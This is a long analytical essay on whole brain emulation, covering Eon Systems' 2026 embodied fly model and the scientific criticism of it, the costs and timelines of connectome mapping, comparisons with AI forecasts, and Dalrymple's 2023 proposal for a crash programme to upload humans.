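Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, and Shiu is its head of engineering. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to brush dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the engineers joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The body has 87 joints and runs in a physics engine, software that calculates forces and contacts.

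The brain model and the virtual body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. If the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates taste neurons in the brain model, and if dust builds up, it activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for one step. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain, and converts it into simple instructions for the body. Two neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming. For feeding, the program reads MN9 directly. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and its new position changes what it senses in the next cycle.

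Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, move the legs. They were trained to imitate the walking of real flies, and they turn an instruction such as "forward" into coordinated steps. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do this, and Eon's fly has none of them. It also uses only a handful of descending neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000. The engineers chose by hand how much a given firing rate should turn the body. The flickering visual activity in the video comes from another model, and Eon Systems concedes that it is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

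Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict where the car will go without modelling the engine. This is a fair defence of the engineering but a less helpful defence of the brain model, because footage of a simulated fly moving smoothly is not much evidence about the brain controlling it.

### What the company claimed, and the two accuracy figures

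Eon's chief executive, Andregg, made a much bigger claim than its engineers did. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that viewers were not watching an animation, and that emulating a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind" (Tangermann, *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*).

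Andregg also presents emulation as an answer to superintelligence, for much the same reasons as GMcGowan. But the same post lists discovering the brain's "intelligence algorithms" as one purpose of the work, and GMcGowan had listed such a discovery as an objection.

Neither accuracy figure in circulation describes the walking fly. The 91% almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments and found that 91% held. Those predictions concern things like whether a cell type responds to water or lifts the rostrum, not whether a fly finds a banana.

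The 95% figure appears in Wissner-Gross's announcement, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which the forum user General_Effort reposted. It describes the 2024 model before it had a body, and it matches the optogenetic screen, in which the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because 92 of those cell types have no effect on the rostrum, so answering "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model did better than that by identifying 10 of the 14 cell types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84% when the screen is excluded.

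### The case against calling it an upload

The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) collected reactions from scientists a week later. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted comparisons with real behaviour on clear measures, and noted that the simulated fly does not fly. Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing a whole fly brain, because the map doesn't show how strong the connections are. Others complained that they couldn't check the work. Eon had published code for the brain model, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the new part, the link between brain and body, was not yet public.

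Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking and balance can hide almost any fault in the brain attached to it. If the brain sends a badly timed signal, the body's controllers turn it into a normal step. The virtual world also hides faults, because there may be only one sensible thing to do at any moment. A few lines of code that made the body groom when dusty, eat at sugar and walk the rest of the time could have produced a very similar film.

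Eon concedes most of this in its technical account. It calls the fly a research and demonstration platform, says that internal state, hormones and learning are largely missing, and warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Asked about the criticism, Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels and that this was an early one. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agreed more directly that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

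Shiu's names are better. If any model that uses real wiring counts as a low level of upload, then his 2024 model was already one, and so was much of earlier computational neuroscience. The difference between a model and an upload matters for AI safety because a generic model with some real wiring offers no assurance about anyone's character.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team at the University of Washington released a study showing how little a walking simulated fly proves. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly body to a network based on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. Random connections carried signals about joint angles and movement from the body's 148 sensors to the worm network's 82 sensory neurons. The team left the worm network unchanged and trained a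 separate artificial network to convert the worm network's motor neuron activity into forces for the fly's legs. They used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error, and rewarded the artificial network for making the body move as real flies had moved.

The result walks very much like a fly. Brunton and colleagues call it scientifically meaningless, because nothing in a worm's wiring could encode how to walk on six legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and the worm's connectome only had to supply activity varied enough for that network to use.

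A little probability shows why this weakens the evidence from Eon's video. Let F mean that the brain model is faithful and B that the fly shows lifelike behaviour. Then

P(F | B) / P(not F | B) = P(F) / P(not F) × P(B | F) / P(B | not F).

A faithful brain emulation would very probably produce lifelike walking, but if the controllers can make almost any brain walk, an unfaithful one would be nearly as likely to. In that case, the video should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the emulation is faithful. The Ir94e experiment is better evidence because a wrong model would probably have failed it.

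The sphinx has weaknesses too, and reviewers for the journal eLife, which published it in August with their comments, found several. Brunton and colleagues assert that a random network would do as well as the worm's, but they didn't test one. A reviewer suggested that the worm's circuits, which produce rhythmic wriggling, might be supplying a useful rhythm for the legs. The paper's partial answer is that the worm neurons fired rhythmically because the stepping legs were driving them. The approach may also work only for repetitive movements, and a worm's brain might do badly at a task like navigating by sight.

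The sphinx also doesn't replicate Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join its pieces, but Eon says the controllers were trained by imitation and the links were chosen by hand. By that account, nobody trained the connection between Eon's brain model and its choice of behaviour, and the circuits that trigger feeding and grooming had passed tests in living flies. That part of the work deserves some credit, but the walking doesn't, because the controllers produce it.

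### New fly maps and the unfinished worm

One of Eon's excuses was that FlyWire mapped only a brain. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist, described brain-only maps as "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. The article describes a map, published in Nature in June 2026, that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord. The map shows that motor neurons respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Much of the control that Eon assigned to artificial controllers therefore happens, in a real fly, in short local loops outside the brain.

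In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the connectome of a male fly's complete central nervous system, including both brain and nerve cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, according to the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025). Even with AI doing much of the tracing, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

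With the nerve cord included, modellers can try to have the fly's own neurons control its legs. They still have to match thousands of motor and sensory neurons to the right muscles and sense organs, and the simulated muscles are still crude. Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of the male connectome playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the projects with available code and found that most did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The Beat Saber player could play only the one song it had learned. In several projects, a flexible trained network produced the behaviour, as in the sphinx.

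Digital worms still can't really crawl, as Schons found, though the worm ought to be far easier to emulate than either fly. One of the sphinx's reviewers called the results of worm modelling "largely unsatisfying". Most worm neurons don't fire spikes, so Shiu's equations don't suit them. Shiu and colleagues also cite experiments in which the worm's wiring was a poor guide to how activity spreads from cell to cell, apparently because many signals travel outside the synapses. The worm's small size may even be a handicap. Nearly every neuron in its network of 302 has its own job, so a mistake about one can spoil a behaviour, while a fly has many similar neurons whose individual errors may average out.

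Flies are easier to emulate than mice or people for reasons besides size. As Mineault notes, fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next, and their wiring determines much of what they do. Learning plays a far larger part in the mammalian cortex. A static map that captures a fly's reflexes might capture much less of what matters in a mammal, so the fly emulations don't establish Wissner-Gross's claim that only scale remains.

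### What a faithful fly would have to do

The easiest test, which Eon could already run, is to replace the fly's connectome with a shuffled or random network, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the virtual fly still finds its food. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends this control in The Transmitter. If the fly does as well with that network, its behaviour is no evidence that the connectome is responsible. Testers should also score the emulation on situations that its builders never used for tuning, and publish how well a simple guess would have done.

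An emulation's internal activity also has to match the fly's. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the animal turns. Experimenters could record the ring in a living fly, put the emulation through the same turns and compare the two. This looks achievable, since a similar integrate-and-fire model has already reproduced the compass. A harder requirement is to match the fly's activity when it is doing nothing in particular. Shiu's model fails this requirement because its neurons don't fire without a stimulus.

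Real flies also respond differently to the same stimulus at different times. A hungry fly reaches for sugar that a full one may ignore, and arousal, mating and recent experience also affect behavior. To reproduce this in a test, an emulation would need some version of the hormones and neuropeptides that current models omit, and it would have to switch states at roughly the right time without an engineer changing the settings.

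The most convincing test, from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, would be whether an emulation keeps what its animal learned before the scan. Eon's fly could not pass it even in principle, because its parts come from several animals and nobody trained any of them before the scan. In a proper trial, researchers might train ten flies to avoid one smell and ten to avoid another, scan all twenty, and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to sort the emulations by the smell they avoid. At 33 person-years per brain, proofreading all twenty would take 660 person-years. Flies keep most of their memories of smells in a region called the mushroom body, so mapping only that region in each fly would take much less work.

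However, a failure would be hard to interpret, because training may change the strength of synapses without changing their number. In that case, a model based only on synapse counts would lack the memory even if the scan were perfect. The experimenters would then have to find a visible sign of a synapse's strength, such as its size, and show in living tissue that it is reliable.

Finally, the emulated fly should be able to learn. Testers could pair a smell with a simulated shock and see whether the fly learns to avoid the smell after about as many trials as a living fly needs, and then forgets at about the same rate. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories, because its equations contain no learning rules. Those rules are hard to measure. Adding plausible ones might produce a fly that learns, but only a comparison with living flies could show whether it learns as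 they do.

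## Dates and costs for a human emulation, set against forecasts for AI

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how researchers might get from emulating a fly's brain to emulating a human's. In a 2026 companion essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons adds dates and prices, and thinks the first human emulation might run in the late 2040s if things go well. That date depends on prices that have been falling fast, and on techniques that nobody has yet used to map a mammal's whole brain.

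### Imaging a brain finely enough

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues put their sustained speed at 100 to 200 million voxels a second. A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel, in this case a cube 10 nanometres wide. If a brain has volume V, the voxels have width d, and each of n microscopes captures r voxels a second, imaging takes

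t = V / (d³ × r × n).

A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ of these voxels, so 20 microscopes running continuously at the top speed would need four years to image it. Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again.

For the newest fly map, seven electron microscopes ran for a year to image the male fly's nervous system, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. That nervous system is roughly one nine-thousandth the size of a mouse brain. The microscopes used a slower method, repeatedly scanning the surface of the tissue and shaving off a very thin layer. At that pace, imaging a mouse brain would take about 65,000 microscope-years instead of 80.

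Light microscopes are much cheaper, but they blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, and the gap at a synapse is a tenth of that. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed it in a gel similar to the absorbent material in diapers, then add water, which makes the gel swell evenly and stretch the tissue. If the tissue grows sixteenfold in every direction, a microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can in effect resolve about 16.

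In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a version of this called LICONN, with a standard laboratory microscope, to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours, sharply enough to trace every neuron. At that speed, imaging a whole mouse brain would take one such microscope about 370 years, nearly five times as long as a 91-beam electron microscope would take.

Much faster light microscopes already exist. One, ExA-SPIM, costs $175,000 to $250,000 and captures voxels about 56 times as fast as the LICONN microscope did. It can image an entire mouse brain in a day for each colour of dye, though far too coarsely to trace the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues think the way forward is to combine LICONN's tissue preparation with optics this fast. If this worked without losing speed or sharpness, imaging a mouse brain would take less than seven microscope-years. This is the best reason to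 expect imaging to become cheap, but nobody has built the combined system yet.

### Tracing each neuron through the images

Human proofreading of the software's work accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a large mapping project, according to E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation. The work is difficult because a single millimetre of nerve fibre, cut into slices 20 nanometres thick, runs through 50,000 images, and a torn or missing slice can interrupt the tracing. A complicated mouse neuron can take 40 hours to proofread, which comes to $400 at $10 an hour.

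E11 labels neurons so that software can recognise them. In its PRISM method, viruses carry the genes for 18 distinctive proteins into a living mouse's brain, and each infected neuron makes a random subset of them. After the mouse dies, researchers expand the tissue and stain it in repeated rounds to see which proteins each fragment contains. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even across a gap of hundreds of micrometres. In a test on 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with these protein barcodes as with a single-colour label.

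Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so about 270 would share each barcode, though most would be too far apart to confuse. Delivery is a larger problem, because a complete map requires reaching nearly all brain cells, and the virus that Zanichelli and colleagues cite reaches 5 to 20% of them when injected into the blood. The method would also be awkward to use on a person, who would have to receive the virus before death because only living neurons can make the proteins. The test covered a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, so any price for barcoding a whole one is a guess.

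Google Research improved the software instead. Its PATHFINDER system, released in May 2025, proposes ways to join fragments and scores each result on whether it looks like a real neuron. It learned from thousands of examples that people had checked. Schons reports that it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an 84-fold improvement.

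Proofreading a mouse brain, which contains 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, would take 625 million hours at the old rate of 800 cubic micrometres an hour, and cost $6.3 billion at $10 an hour. PATHFINDER's rate would cut that to 7.4 million hours and $74 million. But Google Research got this result on unusually good images, and Zanichelli and colleagues want to see it confirmed on other kinds.

### How the price of a mouse map fell

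In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published *Scaling connectomics*, a report on what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. As Schons summarises it, 20 electron microscopes would run for about five years at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each neuron, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons remembers finding brain emulation absurd after seeing these figures.

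Three years later, Schons thinks expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce the same map in about five years for $100 million. Better proofreading alone would not cut the cost that far, since $100 million is less than half of what Wellcome expected to spend on imaging. In E11 Bio's version of the Wellcome figures, aligning the images and separating the neurons by computer costs a further $400 million a year for two years. For the new estimate to hold, imaging and this computer processing must therefore also become several times cheaper.

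The essay isn't entirely consistent about the price. Further on, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, because the cost of the first includes the microscopes. For the first map, $200 million or $300 million seems a safer estimate. That would still be a large drop in cost, though so far it is only a projection.

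The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, proofreaders had finished work on the nerve fibres of about 1,700 neurons. Projects under way in the United States aim to image about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. Changes in federal funding in 2025 seem to have affected one of these, a $33 million project led by Harvard, though the technical work was apparently continuing.

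Computing is further ahead than brain mapping. *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (Kuriyama et al., 2025) describes a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, run by a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it took around 32 seconds to compute each second of activity. No map of a whole mouse cortex exists, so the team generated plausible wiring from data about cell types and the connections between regions, rather than copying the wiring of a particular mouse.

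### From a mouse to 86 billion neurons

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. By the same formula, one 91-beam electron microscope would need about 190,000 years to image a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At their listed prices, the machines alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion. Combining LICONN with faster optics, which is untested, would reduce the work to about 16,000 microscope-years, a conceivable industrial project.

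Proofreading would also have to improve again. At PATHFINDER's present speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours of human work, or roughly nine million people working for a year. The images would fill more than one of the 16 zettabytes of digital storage thought to exist worldwide in 2025, although compression software can already shrink such images 128-fold.

Schons multiplies the price of a mouse map by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. The report's summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human map at $86 billion. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and costs about $100 for small animals today, so the price has halved roughly every five years since 1986. At that pace, it would reach $1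 in the late 2050s. The 2030 projection assumes recent improvements have made the price fall faster than before, and PATHFINDER is some evidence that they have.

A complete map would still not show how each neuron behaves. Light microscopes can follow individual cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible. The remaining option is to infer activity from structure, as Sandberg and Bostrom hope to do. Harvard, Janelia and Google Research are gathering the small-animal data this needs. They have recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then imaged the same animal's brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls the inference speculative and is surprised that so few people are working on it.

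### Schons's dates and what they assume

| Animal | First convincing emulation | Cost | How far off Schons thinks this could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | No range given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

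Schons calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. The dates for the mouse and the human assume that someone first succeeds with a smaller animal, and meeting them would take far more money than the field has ever had. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The human budget also looks too small, because Schons's extrapolation puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, before the cost of building a model from it. Unless mapping gets several times cheaper again by the 2040s, the true cost is closer to the top of the range.

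The emulations in the table would be generic, because Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many brains. The plan Salamon and Shulman described requires the further step of copying a chosen person, and Schons gives no date for that.

Other published dates are no earlier. The Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, said in May 2026 that a human emulation is likely a few decades away. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) combined uncertain estimates about computing, scanning and neuroscience, and gave a median date of 2064. If Schons's schedule slips by the smaller of the two margins, the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2060s, close to Sandberg's median, which he calculated before most of these techniques existed.

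### When forecasters expect AI

Schons began studying emulation mainly out of concern about advanced AI, but is now less certain that it would help because AI is advancing so quickly. The newest forecasts support this doubt.

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, by autumn 2028 models would be completing tasks that take a person a working year. METR's tasks are largely in software, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could run a laboratory, but AI research is mostly software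 work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in the same month. Its authors all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is, if anything, harder to reach than AGI, so Erdil's date for AGI should be no later than 2040. Even so, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

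### How much overlap remains

Taking "late 2040s" to mean 2048, the table shows how long after each AI date the first human emulation would arrive.

| First human emulation | Years after 2027 (AI Futures Project) | Years after 2040 (Erdil) |
|---|---|---|
| On Schons's schedule, 2048 | 21 | 8 |
| 20 years late, 2068 | 41 | 28 |
| 50 years late, 2098 | 71 | 58 |

Even on the most favourable pair of dates, Schons's 2048 for human emulation and Erdil's 2040 for full automation, emulation comes eight years too late to precede AGI. It could still come first, because Erdil's date is a median and full automation could come much later. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 35% chance of full automation arriving after 2048 and a 20% chance that Schons's schedule holds. If these were independent, the chance of having a human emulation in 2048 and not yet having full automation would be 7%. The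 real figure is probably lower, because if AI progresses slowly, so will the software for tracing neurons. On the AI Futures Project's dates, the chance is close to zero.

If emulation only has to arrive before superintelligence, it could come after AGI, but the interval between AGI and superintelligence would have to last about as long as the gaps in the table. The AI Futures Project thinks AI might go from matching the best AI researchers to beating top experts at nearly everything within about a year. Erdil's slower forecast gives emulation more time, though eight years is a long time for AGI to work on AI research without getting far ahead of people. Schons's dates also assume that human scientists do the work, so they are not a good guide if AGI takes over the neuroscience.

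Of the three cases, only a moratorium would let governments set the deadline themselves. A halt that began in 2027 would have to last 21 years if the emulation schedule held, and 41 years if it slipped by 20. If AI develops as slowly as Erdil expects, governments could wait until the late 2030s to begin a halt, which would then need to last about a decade. The moratorium would have to allow emulation work to continue, including work on the AI that traces neurons, which needs to get much better. It would also have to permit the computer that runs the emulation, since Schons estimates that even a simple simulation of a human brain would take about 20,000 graphics chips.

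### What would have to be wrong

Without a moratorium, emulation could come first if AI progress stalled for a long time. METR's trend would have to break soon, and AI would then have to stay below human level for two decades while neuroscience kept its funding. A collapse in investment might break the trend. But much of the recent progress in connectomics came from better AI, so a stall that long would probably slow emulation too.

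Schons may instead be too pessimistic about what specialised tools can do. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work a great deal, but doubts that these gains will multiply through dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry limits how fast tissue can soak, swell and take up stain, and the skills involved can take years to learn. But PATHFINDER, which is nowhere near AGI, cut the largest item in Wellcome's budget by a factor of 84. A few more advances like that could bring the date forward by years. Bringing it forward by twenty years would probably require AI that could plan and run most of the research, and such AI would already be AGI or close to it.

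More spending could speed this up. If a government had 30,000 electron microscopes ready at the start of 2027, it could finish imaging a human brain around the end of 2036, a few years before Erdil's median date but long after the AI Futures Project's. It would have scanned that brain before anyone had emulated a mouse, and so before anyone knew which molecules the scan needed to record. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan missed a necessary molecule, the government would have to start again with another person's brain.

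## The 2023 plan for a crash programme to upload human beings

The most detailed plan for achieving emulation sooner came from David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known online as davidad. He had led a study of the worm's nervous system with grants from Larry Page and Peter Thiel. In May 2023 he spoke at a workshop near Oxford, where thirty researchers discussed whether emulation could be sped up enough to reduce the risk from AI. The workshop's prizes for follow-up projects were $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, according to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed slicing a preserved human brain, enlarging the tissue, imaging it on a vast number of microscopes at once, and using AI to work out how each neuron behaves. Dalrymple thought this might produce human uploads before 2040, given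 unlimited funding. The cost under discussion was about $500 billion over 15 years.

Another speaker, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome, thought an upload might be possible within five years, with a scan costing less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has mapped even a mouse brain.

In November 2023 the forum user jacobjacob questioned Dalrymple about the plan in a written dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also took part. OpenAI was then planning to build an automated alignment researcher. jacobjacob saw uploading as a way to run human researchers faster instead, and thought people might have better grounds for trusting a former human than a language model. Readers disagreed about how much researchers would achieve with the extra time. One thought a community of ordinary researchers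 could solve alignment in a hundred years, if it can be solved at all. Another guessed that these researchers would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone when the hundred years were up.

### Why fast thought points to the membranes

Dalrymple did not propose to copy everything in a brain. He argued that most of its chemistry can be left out:

1. People react quickly, and a reaction passes through many neurons, so each neuron must respond faster still.
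2. In so short a time, molecules can't drift far enough to carry a signal anywhere except across the tiny gap at a synapse.
3. Every other fast signal must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals need a difference in voltage, and in brain tissue such differences exist only across cell membranes.
5. So the processing behind thought happens in membranes and at synapses.

The claim about drifting molecules is ordinary physics. The time a molecule takes to drift a distance x is roughly

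t = x² / 2D,

where D is about half a square micrometre per millisecond for a small molecule. Crossing a 20-nanometre gap takes less than a microsecond. Crossing a cell body 10 micrometres wide takes about a tenth of a second, which is already too slow for one step in a quick reaction.

If the argument works, a scan can ignore the chemical marks on DNA, the networks of genes and the scaffolding inside cells. But Dalrymple thinks people often make the unwarranted assumption that the shapes and connections of the neurons are enough. A neuron's membrane is a film of fatty molecules studded with proteins, which carry out much of the signalling. Some, called receptors, turn an arriving chemical into an electrical signal. Others build that signal into a spike, end the spike, or release the next chemical. Dalrymple expects at least dozens of kinds to matter, differing in their speed, in the ions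 they respond to, and in whether they excite or inhibit. A scan would have to show how densely each kind covers each part of each neuron. The builders of the fly model lacked this information, so they had to guess whether glutamate excites or inhibits.

A reader called Tsvi noticed a gap in the argument. The argument starts from quick reactions, but most of the thinking anyone would want from an alignment researcher takes longer than five minutes, which is enough time for slower chemistry to matter. Another reader gave the example of the worm, which learns what temperature to prefer partly through protein changes inside a neuron. These take several hours, and a scan of membranes and synapses might miss them.

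Thiergart raised the problem of glia, brain cells that aren't neurons but affect how fast neurons conduct signals and how synapses change. Dalrymple replied that glia probably compute with their own membrane proteins, and that they lie inside the tissue a project has to scan anyway. He gave neuronal membrane proteins about a 70% chance of being a blocker, and glia about 30%. He seems to use "blocker" to mean a problem the project would have to solve, not one that would end it.

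Nobody in the dialogue quantified the signals that travel outside synapses. At the workshop, Barry Bentley reported that when two worm neurons are active together, a synapse connects them in only about 1% of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, since two neurons can also become active together through a third. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a list of synapses captures all the signals between neurons.

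### Telling one receptor from another

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse very well, but different receptors look alike in the images. Light microscopes can tell them apart with antibodies, molecules that stick to one particular protein and carry a fluorescent dye. However, there are far more kinds of protein than colours a camera can distinguish.

Dalrymple suggested two ways round this. In serial barcoding, technicians stain the tissue for a few proteins, photograph it, wash the dyes out and repeat with the next few. The tissue may fall apart after many washes. In parallel barcoding, chemists join several dyes into one multicoloured tag, so that each protein has its own combination of colours. Receptors are so small that the dyes must form a single molecule, and Dalrymple, who called chemistry his weakness, wasn't sure how plausible that is. E11 Bio's barcoding is a different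 technique, which identifies whole cells so that software can follow their fibres.

The serial method has since improved. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a long memo on the forum LessWrong, djbinder reports that antibody staining can show four to six targets in one pass and up to 20 over several. That is close to dozens, but each pass requires imaging the brain again. At five targets a pass, 40 kinds of protein would take eight passes. Even with the untested faster optics, imaging a human brain would then take 128,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels, which would take 40 or more passes at the same rate.

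### The X-ray shortcut

A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. These penetrate deep into tissue, so they can image a thick block without photographing it slice by slice. But the beam has a single wavelength and the image records only how much of it gets through, so it is hard to distinguish more than a few labels. Synchrotrons would be the better choice only if synapse size and neuron shape were enough to infer the receptors.

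The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that human brains may have only a few hundred types of neuron, each with much the same behaviour at every synapse, and that a neuron's geometry may be enough to identify its type. Dalrymple thinks this is unlikely, because the brain stores much of what it remembers in the relative numbers of receptors at different synapses. But he hopes the size of a synapse might reveal those numbers.

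When jacobjacob asked for the arithmetic, Dalrymple worked it out on the spot. A human central nervous system of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, enlarged elevenfold in each direction, fills about 1.9 cubic metres. He divided this by the volume each machine could cover in ten years to get the number of machines needed.

| | Light microscopes | Synchrotron X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Can distinguish | Many proteins, if barcoding works | Shapes and a few labels |
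| Machine-years needed | About 6 million | About 3,000 |
| Machines for a ten-year scan | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total for machines | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The figures in the X-ray column depend on engineers making the beamlines ten times faster, which Dalrymple considered uncontroversial. Without that improvement, the cost would be about $30 billion.

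At one microscope per square metre, the light microscopes would need a building about 780 metres on each side. One participant pointed out that prices fall as manufacturers gain experience. If each doubling of output cut the cost by a fifth, the last microscopes would cost 1.4% as much as the first. That estimate seems too optimistic, because manufacturers already make a few hundred similar microscopes a year, so some of those doublings have already happened.

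Even if Seung is right, a project would still need barcoding to learn which shapes go with which receptors. Dalrymple would barcode samples from every area of the brain and use them to infer the receptors everywhere else from X-ray images, though nobody has shown that this can be done.

Logan Collins, who had proposed the X-ray method at the workshop, thought a single optimised beamline might image a human brain in about a year. Dalrymple thought this was optimistic about how many improvements could be combined. The estimate also assumed that the tissue would be expanded only fourfold, which probably gives too coarse an image to measure synapses, though Collins later said he had worked out estimates for elevenfold expansion. A related method, X-ray ptychography, can now resolve details finer than 40 nanometres in uncut brain tissue, but only in samples tens of micrometres across, and djbinder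 calculates that imaging a human brain this way would take millions of years.

Light microscopes have improved more. The LICONN method already needs less than a sixth of the microscope time that Dalrymple allowed, and with the faster optics a ten-year scan would need about 1,600 microscopes per pass instead of 600,000. If that works, there is much less reason to take the shortcut, because light microscopes can also show the receptors.

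### Testing the loop on organoids

One participant considered barcoding a likely obstacle but expected a less clearly defined problem to be worse. A project might never manage to complete the cycle of measuring living tissue, scanning it, simulating it, finding the simulation's errors and going back for better measurements. When a simulation disagrees with the tissue, the cause might be the program, the scan, the original recording or some process nobody has thought of. A bad model with enough adjustable parameters can also be made to fit the data, and the team might then spend years adjusting it without learning what is missing.

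Dalrymple's answer was to practise on organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish. An organoid can be thin enough for researchers to film every neuron as it fires. They could then slice the organoid, scan it with the method they plan to use on a person, and see whether a simulation built from the scan predicts the recorded activity. Because organoids are small and easy to grow, researchers could repeat this cycle many times. Thiergart suggested engineering them to be easier to scan. Dalrymple was wary, because the procedure being tested has to work on unmodified brains.

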